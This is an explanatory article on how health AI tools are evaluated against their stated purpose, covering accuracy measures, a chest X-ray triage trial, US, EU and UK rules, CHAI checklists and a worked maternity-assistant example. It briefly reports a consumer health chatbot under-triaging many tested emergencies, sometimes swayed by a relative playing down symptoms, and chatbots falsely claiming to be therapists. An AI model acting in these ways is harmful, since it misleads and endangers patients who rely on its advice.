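# How health AI tools are evaluated against their stated purpose before deployment

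## What "stated purpose" means for a health AI tool

A health AI tool is software that applies a model learned from data to a medical task, such as finding a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray, estimating a patient's risk of sepsis, or advising someone with a headache whether to see a doctor. Evaluating the tool before deployment means finding out whether it does what its developer built it to do. This requires a written purpose statement, in which the developer sets out what the tool does, for whom, in what setting and with what limits. The legal term for the stated purpose is "intended use" in the US and "intended purpose" in the EU and UK.

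### Purposes and principles

A usable purpose statement is narrow. *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (ITU, 2023), a guide from a joint focus group of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications), gives the example of a tool that identifies patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer should state which age groups the tool suits and whether it is meant for intensive care or other wards. These details determine what a fair test is. If the statement covers only adults in intensive care, poor results in children on a general ward don't count against the tool. Good results in intensive care also wouldn't justify using it on children.

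Principles are general values that any health AI tool should honour. The WHO has six: protecting human autonomy; promoting well-being, safety and the public interest; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; inclusiveness and equity; and AI that is responsive and sustainable. These apply equally to a sepsis alarm and a chatbot, so nobody can test a tool against them until someone works out what a principle such as "equity" would look like for that tool.

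A tool can satisfy its purpose statement and still breach a principle. ITU notes that some skin-cancer classifiers work only on paler skin. If a developer wrote that limit into the purpose statement, the tool could satisfy the statement while excluding a large part of the population. Conversely, a symptom checker could be transparent and free to everyone but still fail at its stated purpose.

### An accurate tool that did not speed up diagnosis

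Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure about a tool, so people tend to treat it as a measure of everything else. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, shows how this can go wrong. It tested qXR, a tool from the Indian company Qure.ai that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study run as part of the trial, reports that in earlier tests qXR flagged most abnormal images and left most normal ones unflagged. The hope was that moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue would mean earlier diagnosis for people with lung cancer.

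Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested that hope on 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care. On randomly chosen weekdays, qXR alerted staff to suspicious images so they could report those first, and on the other days it sent no alerts. Staff could see qXR's marks on the images either way, so the trial isolated the effect of prioritization.

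The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34 with prioritisation. But the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was large enough that a ten-day gain would very probably have shown up. qXR had marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people later diagnosed with lung cancer, so missed cancers do not explain the result. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust where he works. The call to the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the team meeting all came after the report, and none of them had sped up.

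Whether qXR failed its purpose depends on how that purpose is defined. It is certified to help staff identify abnormalities, which the trial could not test because staff had that help on every day of the study. It also sorted the queue well enough to bring reports forward by half a day, so it would have met a stated purpose of "prioritises abnormal X-rays". But patients were not diagnosed sooner, which was the reason for sorting the queue. Faster diagnosis was achievable by other means, since members of the same team had earlier cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 by having radiographers report on the spot and send patients for a CT scan the same day.

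### What the accuracy figures mean

Almost every evaluation includes sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. A user who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That probability is the *positive predictive value*, and it can't be worked out from sensitivity and specificity alone because it also depends heavily on how common the condition is.

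Suppose 10,000 people use a tool that tells them whether their symptoms are an emergency, and 1% of them are having one. The tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Tool raises no alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 90 of the 100 emergencies. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the 9,900 people who have no emergency, which makes 990. Of 1,080 alarms, 90 are real: about 8%. In general,

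positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of users who have the condition. Give the same tool to a group in which 10% have an emergency, say people already in a hospital waiting room, and half of its alarms are real. Nothing about the software has changed. This is one reason why a purpose statement has to name the population, and low prevalence is nothing exotic: in LungIMPACT, lung cancer followed only 0.6% of the X-rays.

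The developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.1% for half the alarms to be real at 1% prevalence, with sensitivity still at 90%. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here. The tool in the table is right 90% of the time, while a tool that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time and miss every emergency.

Real triage tools make both kinds of error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, found studies in which tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, and between 8% and 29% as more urgent. These rates do not exactly match the measures in the table. The 2% may count only potentially harmful errors, and at least one study calculated misses as a share of all assessments, including those for minor complaints, whereas sensitivity is calculated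 only among people who have the condition.

### Two families of tool

The table works when every answer falls into one of four cells, so it suits tools such as image readers and risk scores, which take one defined kind of input and return a label or a number. Testers can't run an image reader on every possible X-ray, but they can draw a few thousand from the population in the purpose statement, have experts label them, and count how often the tool's output matches the experts' labels. If the sample resembles future patients, the tool's error rate on those patients should be similar.

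Nearly all the evidence and customary practices in this field come from that family. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list by September 2026, none of which used generative AI. Most are in radiology, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list.

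Generative tools use a language model to produce free text or other open-ended output, and a user can type anything into them. Twenty symptoms, each of which a user may or may not mention, make more than a million combinations, and differences in wording, spelling, language and earlier conversation add many more. The same message can also get a different answer each time. Users can also ask about things outside the stated purpose, such as asking a pregnancy assistant about a toddler's rash. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA accepted that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares the problem to examining a medical student, whom no school can test on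 every case they will see in their career.

Testers therefore have to choose their cases, and that choice can greatly affect the results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient cases, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The tool handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of all the emergencies tested. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it recommended a check-up within a day or two. A test limited to textbook emergencies would have made the tool look much safer. Adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms also shifted the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. The 52% figure applies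 to these 60 cases and is not an estimate of how often real users get bad advice, because real users bring a different mix of cases.

Free text is also difficult to evaluate because somebody has to decide what counts as a right answer. Three paragraphs that recommend hospital only in the last line, after much reassurance, are harder to mark than "Go to hospital now."

### Who decides what before release

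The developer makes the earliest decisions: what the tool is for, which data to train and test it on, and when to put it forward. In its briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington interprets the FDA's position to mean that a developer who builds on another company's language model still has to evaluate the finished product.

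The regulator decides whether the tool is a medical device, how risky it is, and whether the evidence supports the purpose the developer claims. qXR, for instance, has a European CE certificate in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. Some software is released without this review. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

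Even when a tool has a certificate, the buyer, usually a hospital or health system, decides whether it suits its own patients, staff, computers and budget. English buyers can consult the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what is worth using. NICE reviewed AI for chest X-rays and found too little evidence to recommend any product, though some hospitals were already using qXR routinely.

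Clinicians decide how much weight to give the tool's output for each patient. In LungIMPACT, a radiologist or reporting radiographer wrote the final report and could dismiss what the software had marked. Clinicians also supply most of the expert judgements that testers score a tool against. Patients have the least say. ITU recommends that developers design tools with patients, but in many evaluations their only formal choice is whether to take part. Notices in the LungIMPACT X-ray departments explained how to opt out, and one person did, which could mean that patients broadly approved or that they hadn't read the notices.

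The parties disagree about who should be responsible for evaluating these tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that in October 2026 groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is surely true of the devices' inner workings, which hospitals seldom see. But ITU describes tools that perform worse or fail entirely when moved to a different population or setting, and only the hospital has its own patients' data, so it will have to do some of the checking regardless of who is liable.

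### The order of evaluation

The WHO and ITU focus group divides this work into four phases, with ethics and cost considered in each. Its guide is advisory and does not replace a regulator's approval. Developers can follow the phases in order, or combine them when using an existing tool with a new population.

*Purpose and suitability* comes before any measurement of performance. The developer describes the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits and the possible harms, shows that the tool works with the computer systems around it, and tries it with users. The developer should also show that AI is the best available solution, since a hospital short of CT appointments may gain more from a second scanner. ITU separates benefits to the patient, to the clinical workflow and to the health system, which is much easier to do before a trial than after it. LungIMPACT found a benefit to workflow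 but none to the patient.

*Algorithmic validation* tests the model on stored data. The data must include cases that are new to the model, preferably from other hospitals, because data held back from the training set shares all its peculiarities. Testers report sensitivity, specificity and similar measures for the whole population and for groups in which the tool might do worse. They compare these results with current practice, which usually means a health professional doing the same task. They can also run a reader study, in which clinicians do the task with and without the tool. This part of the guide best suits tools with fixed outputs, because its measures require answers that can be marked right or wrong, and marking a generative tool's answers takes a lot of work.

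*Clinical validation* puts the whole tool into real care and compares it with a relevant alternative on an outcome that matters. This is needed because, according to ITU, good sensitivity and specificity do not automatically improve clinical outcomes. Randomised trials are the benchmark, though the focus group accepts well-designed observational studies for some tools, particularly low-risk ones. The early accuracy tests of qXR were algorithmic validation. Only a clinical validation such as LungIMPACT could have revealed the queue for CT scans. Between algorithmic and clinical validation, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the tool processes live patient data but nobody acts on its output.

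*Monitoring* begins at release and lasts as long as the tool is in use. Patients and clinicians are usually the first to notice a problem, so they need a way to report it. Auditors then trace errors back to the model or to the way a hospital set it up. Some harms are hard to trace, because a wrong reading may lead to a wrong treatment and, months later, to a bad outcome that nobody connects with the software.

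## Writing a purpose statement that can be tested

A developer usually writes the purpose statement long before testing begins, and rarely with testers in mind. The sales team wants it broad, and the lawyers may want it worded so that the product doesn't count as a medical device. But the tests depend on its wording, and regulators look well beyond the "intended use" paragraph to work out what a product is for.

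### What the law counts as the purpose

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. "Objective" means that the FDA infers the intent from evidence and doesn't have to accept the company's account of it. That evidence includes labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A use that the company never advertised can also count as intended if the company knows that people offer or use the product for it. However, once the FDA has authorised a device, the company's knowledge that clinicians also use it for something else does not by itself prove that the company intends that use.

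The law firm Sidley notes in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect* (2021) that the FDA no longer needs a promotional claim to establish an intended use. Promotional claims still matter because, under a companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, a device's directions can be inadequate if they omit a use that the company advertises or one that is common. A narrow label therefore doesn't protect a company that advertises its device for broader uses.

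European definitions rely more on the manufacturer's own documents. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the intended purpose is the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation (its formal review of the clinical evidence). The EU AI Act, which covers all kinds of AI systems, has a similar definition that adds the specific context and conditions of use. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that is likely given ordinary human behaviour. UK law counts labelling, instructions and promotional material, which the regulator reads as an objective observer would. Under all these laws a marketing page is part of the purpose statement, so an evaluation needs to cover the claims on a tool's website as well as those on its label.

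The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) to WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, shows how much evidence can count in determining a product's purpose. WHOOP sold a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, and argued that it was for wellness, not diagnosis. The FDA looked at the company's website, which promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and at the display, which used green, yellow and orange to show a target range. It concluded that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the feature's design. It also noted that people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

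The "inherently associated" argument is open to challenge. Taken literally, it would seem to cover bathroom scales, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) closed the case in June 2026, after WHOOP had changed the feature and its labelling and the FDA had updated its guidance on wellness products. The letter does not describe WHOOP's changes, so other developers have little to copy.

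### How US rules turn on wording

In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that determine which health software it oversees. Neither is binding, but developers write their purpose statements with both in mind.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers tools that advise clinicians. Such a tool is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines. It must give recommendations to a health professional without dictating the decision. Finally, the professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

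A few words in a tool's stated purpose can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce them against a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided a single risk score is the only sensible output. If the same tool predicts the risk "in the next 24 hours", the FDA will regulate it. Similarly, the FDA will regulate a tool that recommends a care pathway for back pain after an injury, but it doesn't intend to enforce its rules if the pain is chronic.

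At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained these distinctions by saying that a clinician who is warned about the next 24 hours has no time to examine the reasoning behind the warning. He added that this does not disqualify every 24-hour prediction from the exemption. A tool built on a language model can also qualify if the clinician can check its recommendations.

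Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers cannot qualify for the exemption, because the FDA treats it as a device. For example, a list of possible causes for a cough may be exempt when shown to a doctor but count as a device when shown to the patient.

Consumer products can also avoid FDA device regulation by qualifying as wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out the conditions. The product must be low-risk and promote a healthy lifestyle. If it uses a sensor to estimate a measure such as blood pressure, it must not prompt specific clinical action or substitute for an authorised device, and any numbers that resemble clinical ones need validation. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) gives the example of a wearable that estimates blood glucose to show the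 effects of food, which can qualify if its maker specifically rules out use by people with diabetes or pre-diabetes.

A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional when a reading is outside the normal range. But according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, the notification can't mention a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. This gives developers an awkward incentive to write less informative warnings, which can keep a product out of regulation. The regulatory status of wellness chatbots is still unclear because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the updated guidance does not specifically address AI products.

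### The parts of a testable statement

*Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), advises that a purpose statement is probably wrong if the developer could not run a trial or gather clinical evidence to show that the tool does what the statement describes.

MHRA asks for four elements: what the software does, which patients it is for, who operates it, and where. "What the software does" covers a lot, so it helps to split it up. A full statement then names eight things:

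- the user
- the patient group
- the condition
- the input
- the output
- how far the tool directs or takes action
- the setting
- the exclusions

The user and the patient are often different people, as when an optometrist scans someone's eyes. It also matters how far the tool directs care, because a tool that lists options needs different evidence from one that gives an order or books an ambulance. Covington reports that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper uses the degree of direction as one of two measures of risk. The setting includes the computers as well as the building.

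The MHRA gives the example of an invented eye-scanning product for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The developer first describes it as "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes" and alerting users when to refer them, but the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The improved version is specific enough for a tester to start recruiting patients. It limits the product to that group and to stage 1 disease, names trained optometrists as the users, lists the compatible scanners and operating systems, and specifies at least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

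Even the improved version, which says the software will "assist in the identification" of the disease, doesn't specify what the optometrist should do with a positive result. MHRA lists this omission as a common fault, because a tester who doesn't know what decision the output should influence can measure the software's accuracy but not its usefulness.

If the purpose statement doesn't specify the patient group, MHRA assumes the largest possible one, and the evidence has to cover all of it. A developer whose product bundles several functions also has to supply evidence for each of them. MHRA gives the example of a triage product made up of separate predictors for sepsis, cardiac arrest and other conditions.

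A specific statement can also be wrong. In another invented case, a developer says that family doctors can use its ultrasound software to look for gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. All the test images came from specialist radiographers at one centre, and the patients were aged 43 to 79 and mostly women. The developer has to study how the software performs when family doctors use it and restrict the statement to ages 45 to 75, which delays the product by two years. It plans to add younger patients once it has the evidence. MHRA generally prefers developers to start with a narrow purpose and expand it later.

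### Chatbots whose makers disclaim medical use

General-purpose chatbots don't fit this scheme well. Their makers commonly state in the terms of use that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but people use it for both. MedTech Dive cites a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for their mental health. MedTech Dive also reports that William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

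US law gives the FDA room to act. A company's knowledge of how people use its product can be evidence of intent, and the exception for clinicians' unapproved uses applies to devices the FDA has already dealt with. The WHOOP case also suggests that a disclaimer offers little protection. But commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive, and Covington notes that the FDA's August discussion paper leaves open which generative functions are devices.

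There is a reasonable argument for this restraint. WHOOP designed a blood-pressure display, whereas the maker of a general chatbot designed a product that answers questions on any subject. If knowing that people use a product for medical purposes were enough to establish intent, search engines would be medical devices too. The argument is much weaker for a product such as ChatGPT Health, whose name and design encourage health questions.

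In February 2026 the UK's MHRA brought together developers, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives to discuss tools built on language models. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not MHRA policy. Delegates thought that verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" and "assess" tend to imply a medical purpose, as can a product name like "Clinical Companion". They thought simple disclaimers were not enough and wanted a product's status to depend on its actual functions and risks.

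They also distinguished "You may have this disease", which leaves the decision to the user, from "You have this disease", which does not. This distinction seems fragile because a frightened user may act the same way on either sentence, and the same language model could produce one sentence one day and the other the next.

Delegates preferred technical guardrails, such as restricting a tool to predefined uses or having it refer users to a professional when they describe something dangerous. But they saw a risk that users who find a regulated tool too restrictive would switch to a general chatbot that will answer anything.

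The disclaimer is of little use to an evaluator, whatever its legal force. An evaluator who took it at face value would leave out all the medical questions, which are the ones where a bad answer could hurt people. The test has to start from how people actually use the tool.

### Critical user journeys

One way to write a testable purpose statement is to use *critical user journeys*, a method from user experience research. Each journey describes who is using the tool, what they want, and the steps they take to get it. A team lists the journeys that matter most and chooses its test cases and measures to match. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, recommends this method as the starting point of a wider framework for evaluating generative tools.

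The first example is a member of the public who types in symptoms to find out what might be causing them. The main risk is to safety, because the tool may fail to point out a warning sign or may alarm someone who is fine. The answer could also be factually wrong, or so vague that the user doesn't know what to do next. For a clinician who uses a tool to draft a discharge summary, the main risk is inaccuracy, because an invented fact or an omission ends up in the medical record.

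The list also has to include foreseeable misuse. Some users will rely on the tool for things it was never meant to do, and others will try to get around its safety filters. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also suggest scoring each answer for "scope", meaning whether it defers to licensed professionals where it should and avoids diagnoses and treatment plans beyond the tool's purpose. This score tests whether the tool stays within the limits in its purpose statement.

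The method depends heavily on who lists the critical journeys. A company with millions of past conversations can count what people ask, while a new developer has to interview likely users and guess. The paper contains no rule for deciding which journeys are critical, so a developer could leave out the ones its tool handles badly without saying so. Publishing the list would at least let others notice omissions.

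### A statement for the maternity assistant

Suppose a US company is building an assistant that tells pregnant users by text message when to seek urgent care. Its first purpose statement might read:

> An AI companion that supports women throughout pregnancy with trusted health advice, at any time. Not a substitute for professional medical advice.

The only claim here that a tester could easily check is "at any time", by texting it at three in the morning.

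The team then lists some journeys. A user who is 34 weeks pregnant has a bad headache and blurred vision late at night, and wants to know whether she can wait until morning. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. A man texts because his partner is bleeding. Someone asks whether she can take a second blood-pressure tablet. A woman who gave birth last week has a fever. The team decides that the assistant should handle the first two and redirect the others, and rewrites the statement:

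> The assistant is for adults who are at least 20 weeks pregnant with one baby and registered with a participating clinic, and for partners or relatives texting on their behalf. The user describes a new symptom by text message in English or Spanish. The assistant covers bleeding, severe headache, changes in vision, reduced movement of the baby, leaking fluid, signs of early labour, and fever. It may ask follow-up questions before giving one of three instructions: go to hospital now, phone the clinic today, or mention it at the next appointment. It does not name a diagnosis, advise on medicines or contact anyone for the user. It is for use at home between appointments, alongside the clinic's phone line. If a message is outside these limits, the assistant tells the user so and gives the clinic's number, or tells them to call emergency services if they may be in immediate danger.

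| Element | What the new wording makes testable |
|---|---|
| User | Whether the advice is still right when a partner describes the symptoms second-hand |
| Patient group | Performance on cases drawn from the right stage of pregnancy, with emergencies as common as they are at these clinics |
| Condition | Missed emergencies, counted separately for each listed symptom |
| Input | Whether the same case gets the same instruction in English and Spanish, and with typos or missing details |
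| Output | How often the instruction is less urgent, or more urgent, than the one clinicians would give |
| How far it directs | Whether any answer names a diagnosis or suggests a dose |
| Setting | Whether people at home, without a clinician, understand the instruction and can follow it |
| Exclusions | How many out-of-scope messages the assistant recognises and redirects correctly |

The three instructions make the biggest difference because each conversation now has to end with one of them, so testers can count errors much as they would for an image reader. The assistant still writes free text, so testers will also have to read the text around the instruction in case it undercuts the advice.

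An exclusion works only if the assistant can detect when it applies. It can't tell from a message about a headache that the user is expecting twins, so the clinic has to record this at registration or the assistant has to ask. Pre-eclampsia is more common in twin pregnancies, so excluding them may deny advice to the users who need it most. It would be reasonable to exclude them at first because of a lack of test data, but not just to get better results.

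The new statement also makes the assistant's legal position in the US clearer. The assistant gives recommendations directly to patients, so it is a device under the January guidance, and the disclaimer in the first statement would not have changed that. To present it as a wellness product, the company would have to remove the instruction to go to hospital, which was the reason for building the assistant.

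## Turning principles into measurable criteria

A purpose statement describes what a tool is for but not how well it has to work. The maternity assistant could fit its statement exactly and still tell half the users with an emergency to wait. To rule that out, the team needs criteria, which are requirements that a test can show the tool meets or fails. Some follow directly from the purpose statement, such as the requirement that every conversation end with one of the three instructions. Criteria based on principles such as safety and fairness are harder to write, because people agree on these principles partly because they are vague.

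### From principle to pass mark

It takes five steps to get from a principle to something a tool can fail. Take equity, and the skin-cancer classifiers that work only on paler skin:

1. *Principle:* the tool should be equitable.
2. *Claim about this tool:* it finds melanoma as reliably on dark skin as on light skin.
3. *Measurable quantity:* sensitivity, calculated separately for each range of skin tones.
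4. *Test data:* photographs with biopsy results, from the kind of clinic that will use the tool, including enough melanomas on dark skin.
5. *Pass mark:* say, at least 90% sensitivity in every group, and no more than five points between the best group and the worst.

The second and third steps need the most judgement. "Equitable" could also have meant that people with dark skin can get an appointment at a clinic that has the tool, which photographs can't test. And a team that chose to measure overall sensitivity could overlook the problem, because if 5% of the melanomas in the test were on dark skin, a tool that missed all of them could still score 95%.

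An accurate figure can still fail to support the claim someone makes with it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example from self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California collected reports of how often companies' test vehicles dropped out of automated driving, but did not intend them as a safety ranking. Each company chose its own routes and conditions, so the counts reflected those choices as well as the quality of the software. Lin and colleagues add that a count of incidents means little without the number of opportunities for one, and the same is true of complaints about a symptom checker.

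### CHAI's questions

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US consortium that includes medical centres and technology companies, has broken down usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security into long lists of yes-or-no questions. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) spreads the review over four checkpoints: at the planning stage, before a small pilot, before full release, and repeatedly while the tool is in use. Expert groups drafted the material for each area. CHAI then surveyed its wider community and mostly kept what at least half of the respondents rated "extremely important".

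A team has 178 questions to answer before the pilot. One usefulness question is whether "the AI solution directly targets the stated problem", and one transparency question is "Have clear decision thresholds for the model been established to guide its usage effectively?" The fairness questions include whether the team's measures match the definition of fairness it chose during planning. The safety questions include whether the team has decided how the tool should behave when it fails, and the privacy questions include whether the output could identify someone.

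CHAI (2024) lists 56 more questions for the end of the pilot, including whether the tool is "superior to the standard of care in terms of benefits, risks, and costs". A tool like qXR, which sorted the X-ray queue well but did not lead to earlier diagnosis, might pass the first checkpoint but fail this one.

Most of these questions turn the principle into a claim, and some turn it into a quantity, but they don't set pass marks. CHAI describes the checklist as evidence for a go or no-go decision and "not as a binary pass-fail assessment". This is reasonable for a list that has to cover everything from chatbots to surgical robots, but it means that two hospitals could fill in the same checklist with the same evidence and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule.

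CHAI (2025) has since gone further by suggesting numerical thresholds for particular kinds of tool. In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for chatbots that give general health advice, fewer than 0.01% of conversations should be unsafe. When people score the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, the average should be at least 4.0 for every group of users, with a disparity of no more than half a point between groups. The *T&E Framework* for clinical decision support, which covers tools that advise clinicians, suggests figures for measures such as agreement with medical guidelines. It also suggests that accuracy should differ by at most about 5–10% between sites or demographic groups, but it has "No specific benchmark" for its other two measures of performance across groups or for any of its safety measures.

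Turning a principle into a number does not always improve it. CHAI's count of unsafe conversations includes misinformation, failed triage and an inappropriate tone, so a curt reply counts as much as a missed haemorrhage. The share of emergencies a chatbot can miss within the limit of 0.01% of all conversations also depends on how common emergencies are. If 1% of conversations concern an emergency, it could miss one emergency in a hundred before reaching the limit, and if only 0.1% do, it could miss one in ten.

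### Documents and results

A team can answer many of CHAI's questions by producing a document. For example, CHAI asks whether the team has drawn up an error matrix, a table of right and wrong answers like the one for emergencies in the first section. A team that has made this table can answer yes, even if the table shows that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

In one of CHAI's sample entries, the question is whether the team will compare patients' outcomes across social groups. The team reports that it has done so, and that Black patients had more emergency admissions after discharge than other patients at the same risk threshold. The reviewer notes the problem and marks the criterion as partly met, even though the team had made the comparison the question required. A performance criterion would have set a limit on the difference between groups, and the tool could have failed it.

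Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* that the British standard BS30440, published in 2023, has 18 criteria, each split into clauses that an external auditor can check against the developer's documentary evidence. This is stricter than a self-assessment. However, the standard assumes that the supplier knows how the model was designed, and a company that builds on someone else's language model may not. Sujan and colleagues say that such a supplier would not comply unless it could design an "assurance wrapper" around the model, which the standard does not yet cover.

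Some criteria can only be checked through documents, such as who has the authority to switch a model off and whether the patients whose records trained it gave consent. Test results also need documents behind them, because 95% sensitivity means little to a reader who can't find out which patients were in the test. But a long column of ticks for documents can be mistaken for proof that the tool works. An evaluator can guard against this by noting next to each criterion whether it requires a document or a measured result.

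Evaluators already have many questions to choose from. In *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, Chew and Ngiam (2026) condensed 30 existing frameworks into one, and the result was again a set of probing questions and pointers.

### CHAI's guide and South Korea's guideline

*A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (2026) compares CHAI's guide with the Trustworthy AI guideline issued by South Korea's science ministry. Seven experts, four in the US and three in South Korea, read the same documents and scored both guides from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive) on seven dimensions. They first scored alone, then resolved differences by returning to the documents and discussing them until everyone accepted a single score.

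| Dimension | CHAI | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage of the tool's life cycle | 4 | 5 |
| Practical tools, such as checklists and templates | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 3 | 5 |
| Range of people involved | 4 | 4 |
| Operational maturity | 2 | 4 |
| Public access to the materials | 5 | 3 |

South Korea's higher scores come mainly from the government and legislation backing its guideline. CHAI's materials were more technical and easier to obtain, but few health systems had adopted them.

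Before the discussion, the experts agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.64 for CHAI and 0.47 for South Korea (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They differed most over South Korea's core principles. Five gave a 5, meaning that the guideline consistently turned its principles into actionable guidance, and the other two gave a 3, meaning that it had several principles but had not put them into operation. The agreed score of 5 does not show this split. If experts reading the same documents can't agree on whether a principle has become practical, developers will probably struggle to judge this too.

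The study scored the two instruments as documents and did not test whether either makes any tool safer or fairer. It found that patients had little say in both. It reports no numerical pass marks in either, but it did not assess whether they were present, so a guide could score 5 on every dimension without containing any numbers. The comparison does not cover CHAI's later frameworks for chatbots and decision support.

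### Naming the ways a tool can cause harm

A test can show how often a tool fails in a particular way, but not that the tool is safe in general. Manufacturers list the ways a tool could fail by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They start with the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and work out the chain of events through which each could hurt someone. They then estimate the risk, which the standard defines as the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

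The manufacturer compares each risk with limits it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, the best remedy is to change the design. The next best is to add a protective measure, and a warning to the user comes last. The manufacturer then checks that the remedy works and hasn't created a new hazard. ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two careful companies can follow it and set different limits.

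For the maternity assistant, the worst chain of events might start when a user with a headache and blurred vision gets the instruction to mention it at her next appointment. She stays at home, and her pre-eclampsia progresses to seizures. The likelihood of this has two parts: how often the assistant gives the wrong instruction, and how often a wrong instruction leads to harm, since some users will feel worse and phone the clinic anyway. Suppose the clinics see 10,000 conversations a year, of which 100 are emergencies. If the assistant gets 5% of the emergencies wrong, and one in five of those users comes to serious harm, then

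100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 serious injury or death a year.

The developer can do little about the one in five. But the 5% is the share of emergencies that the assistant misses, or 1 minus its sensitivity, and testers can measure that. The first entries in the team's list might look like this, with likelihoods that are guesses until testing replaces them:

| Failure | How it could cause harm | Severity | Likelihood |
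|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency gets a less urgent instruction | Treatment comes too late | Death or lasting injury | Occasional |
| The right instruction comes with text that plays it down | The user decides to wait | Death or lasting injury | Occasional |
| A minor symptom gets "go to hospital now" | A needless journey, and less trust in the next alarm | Usually minor | Frequent |

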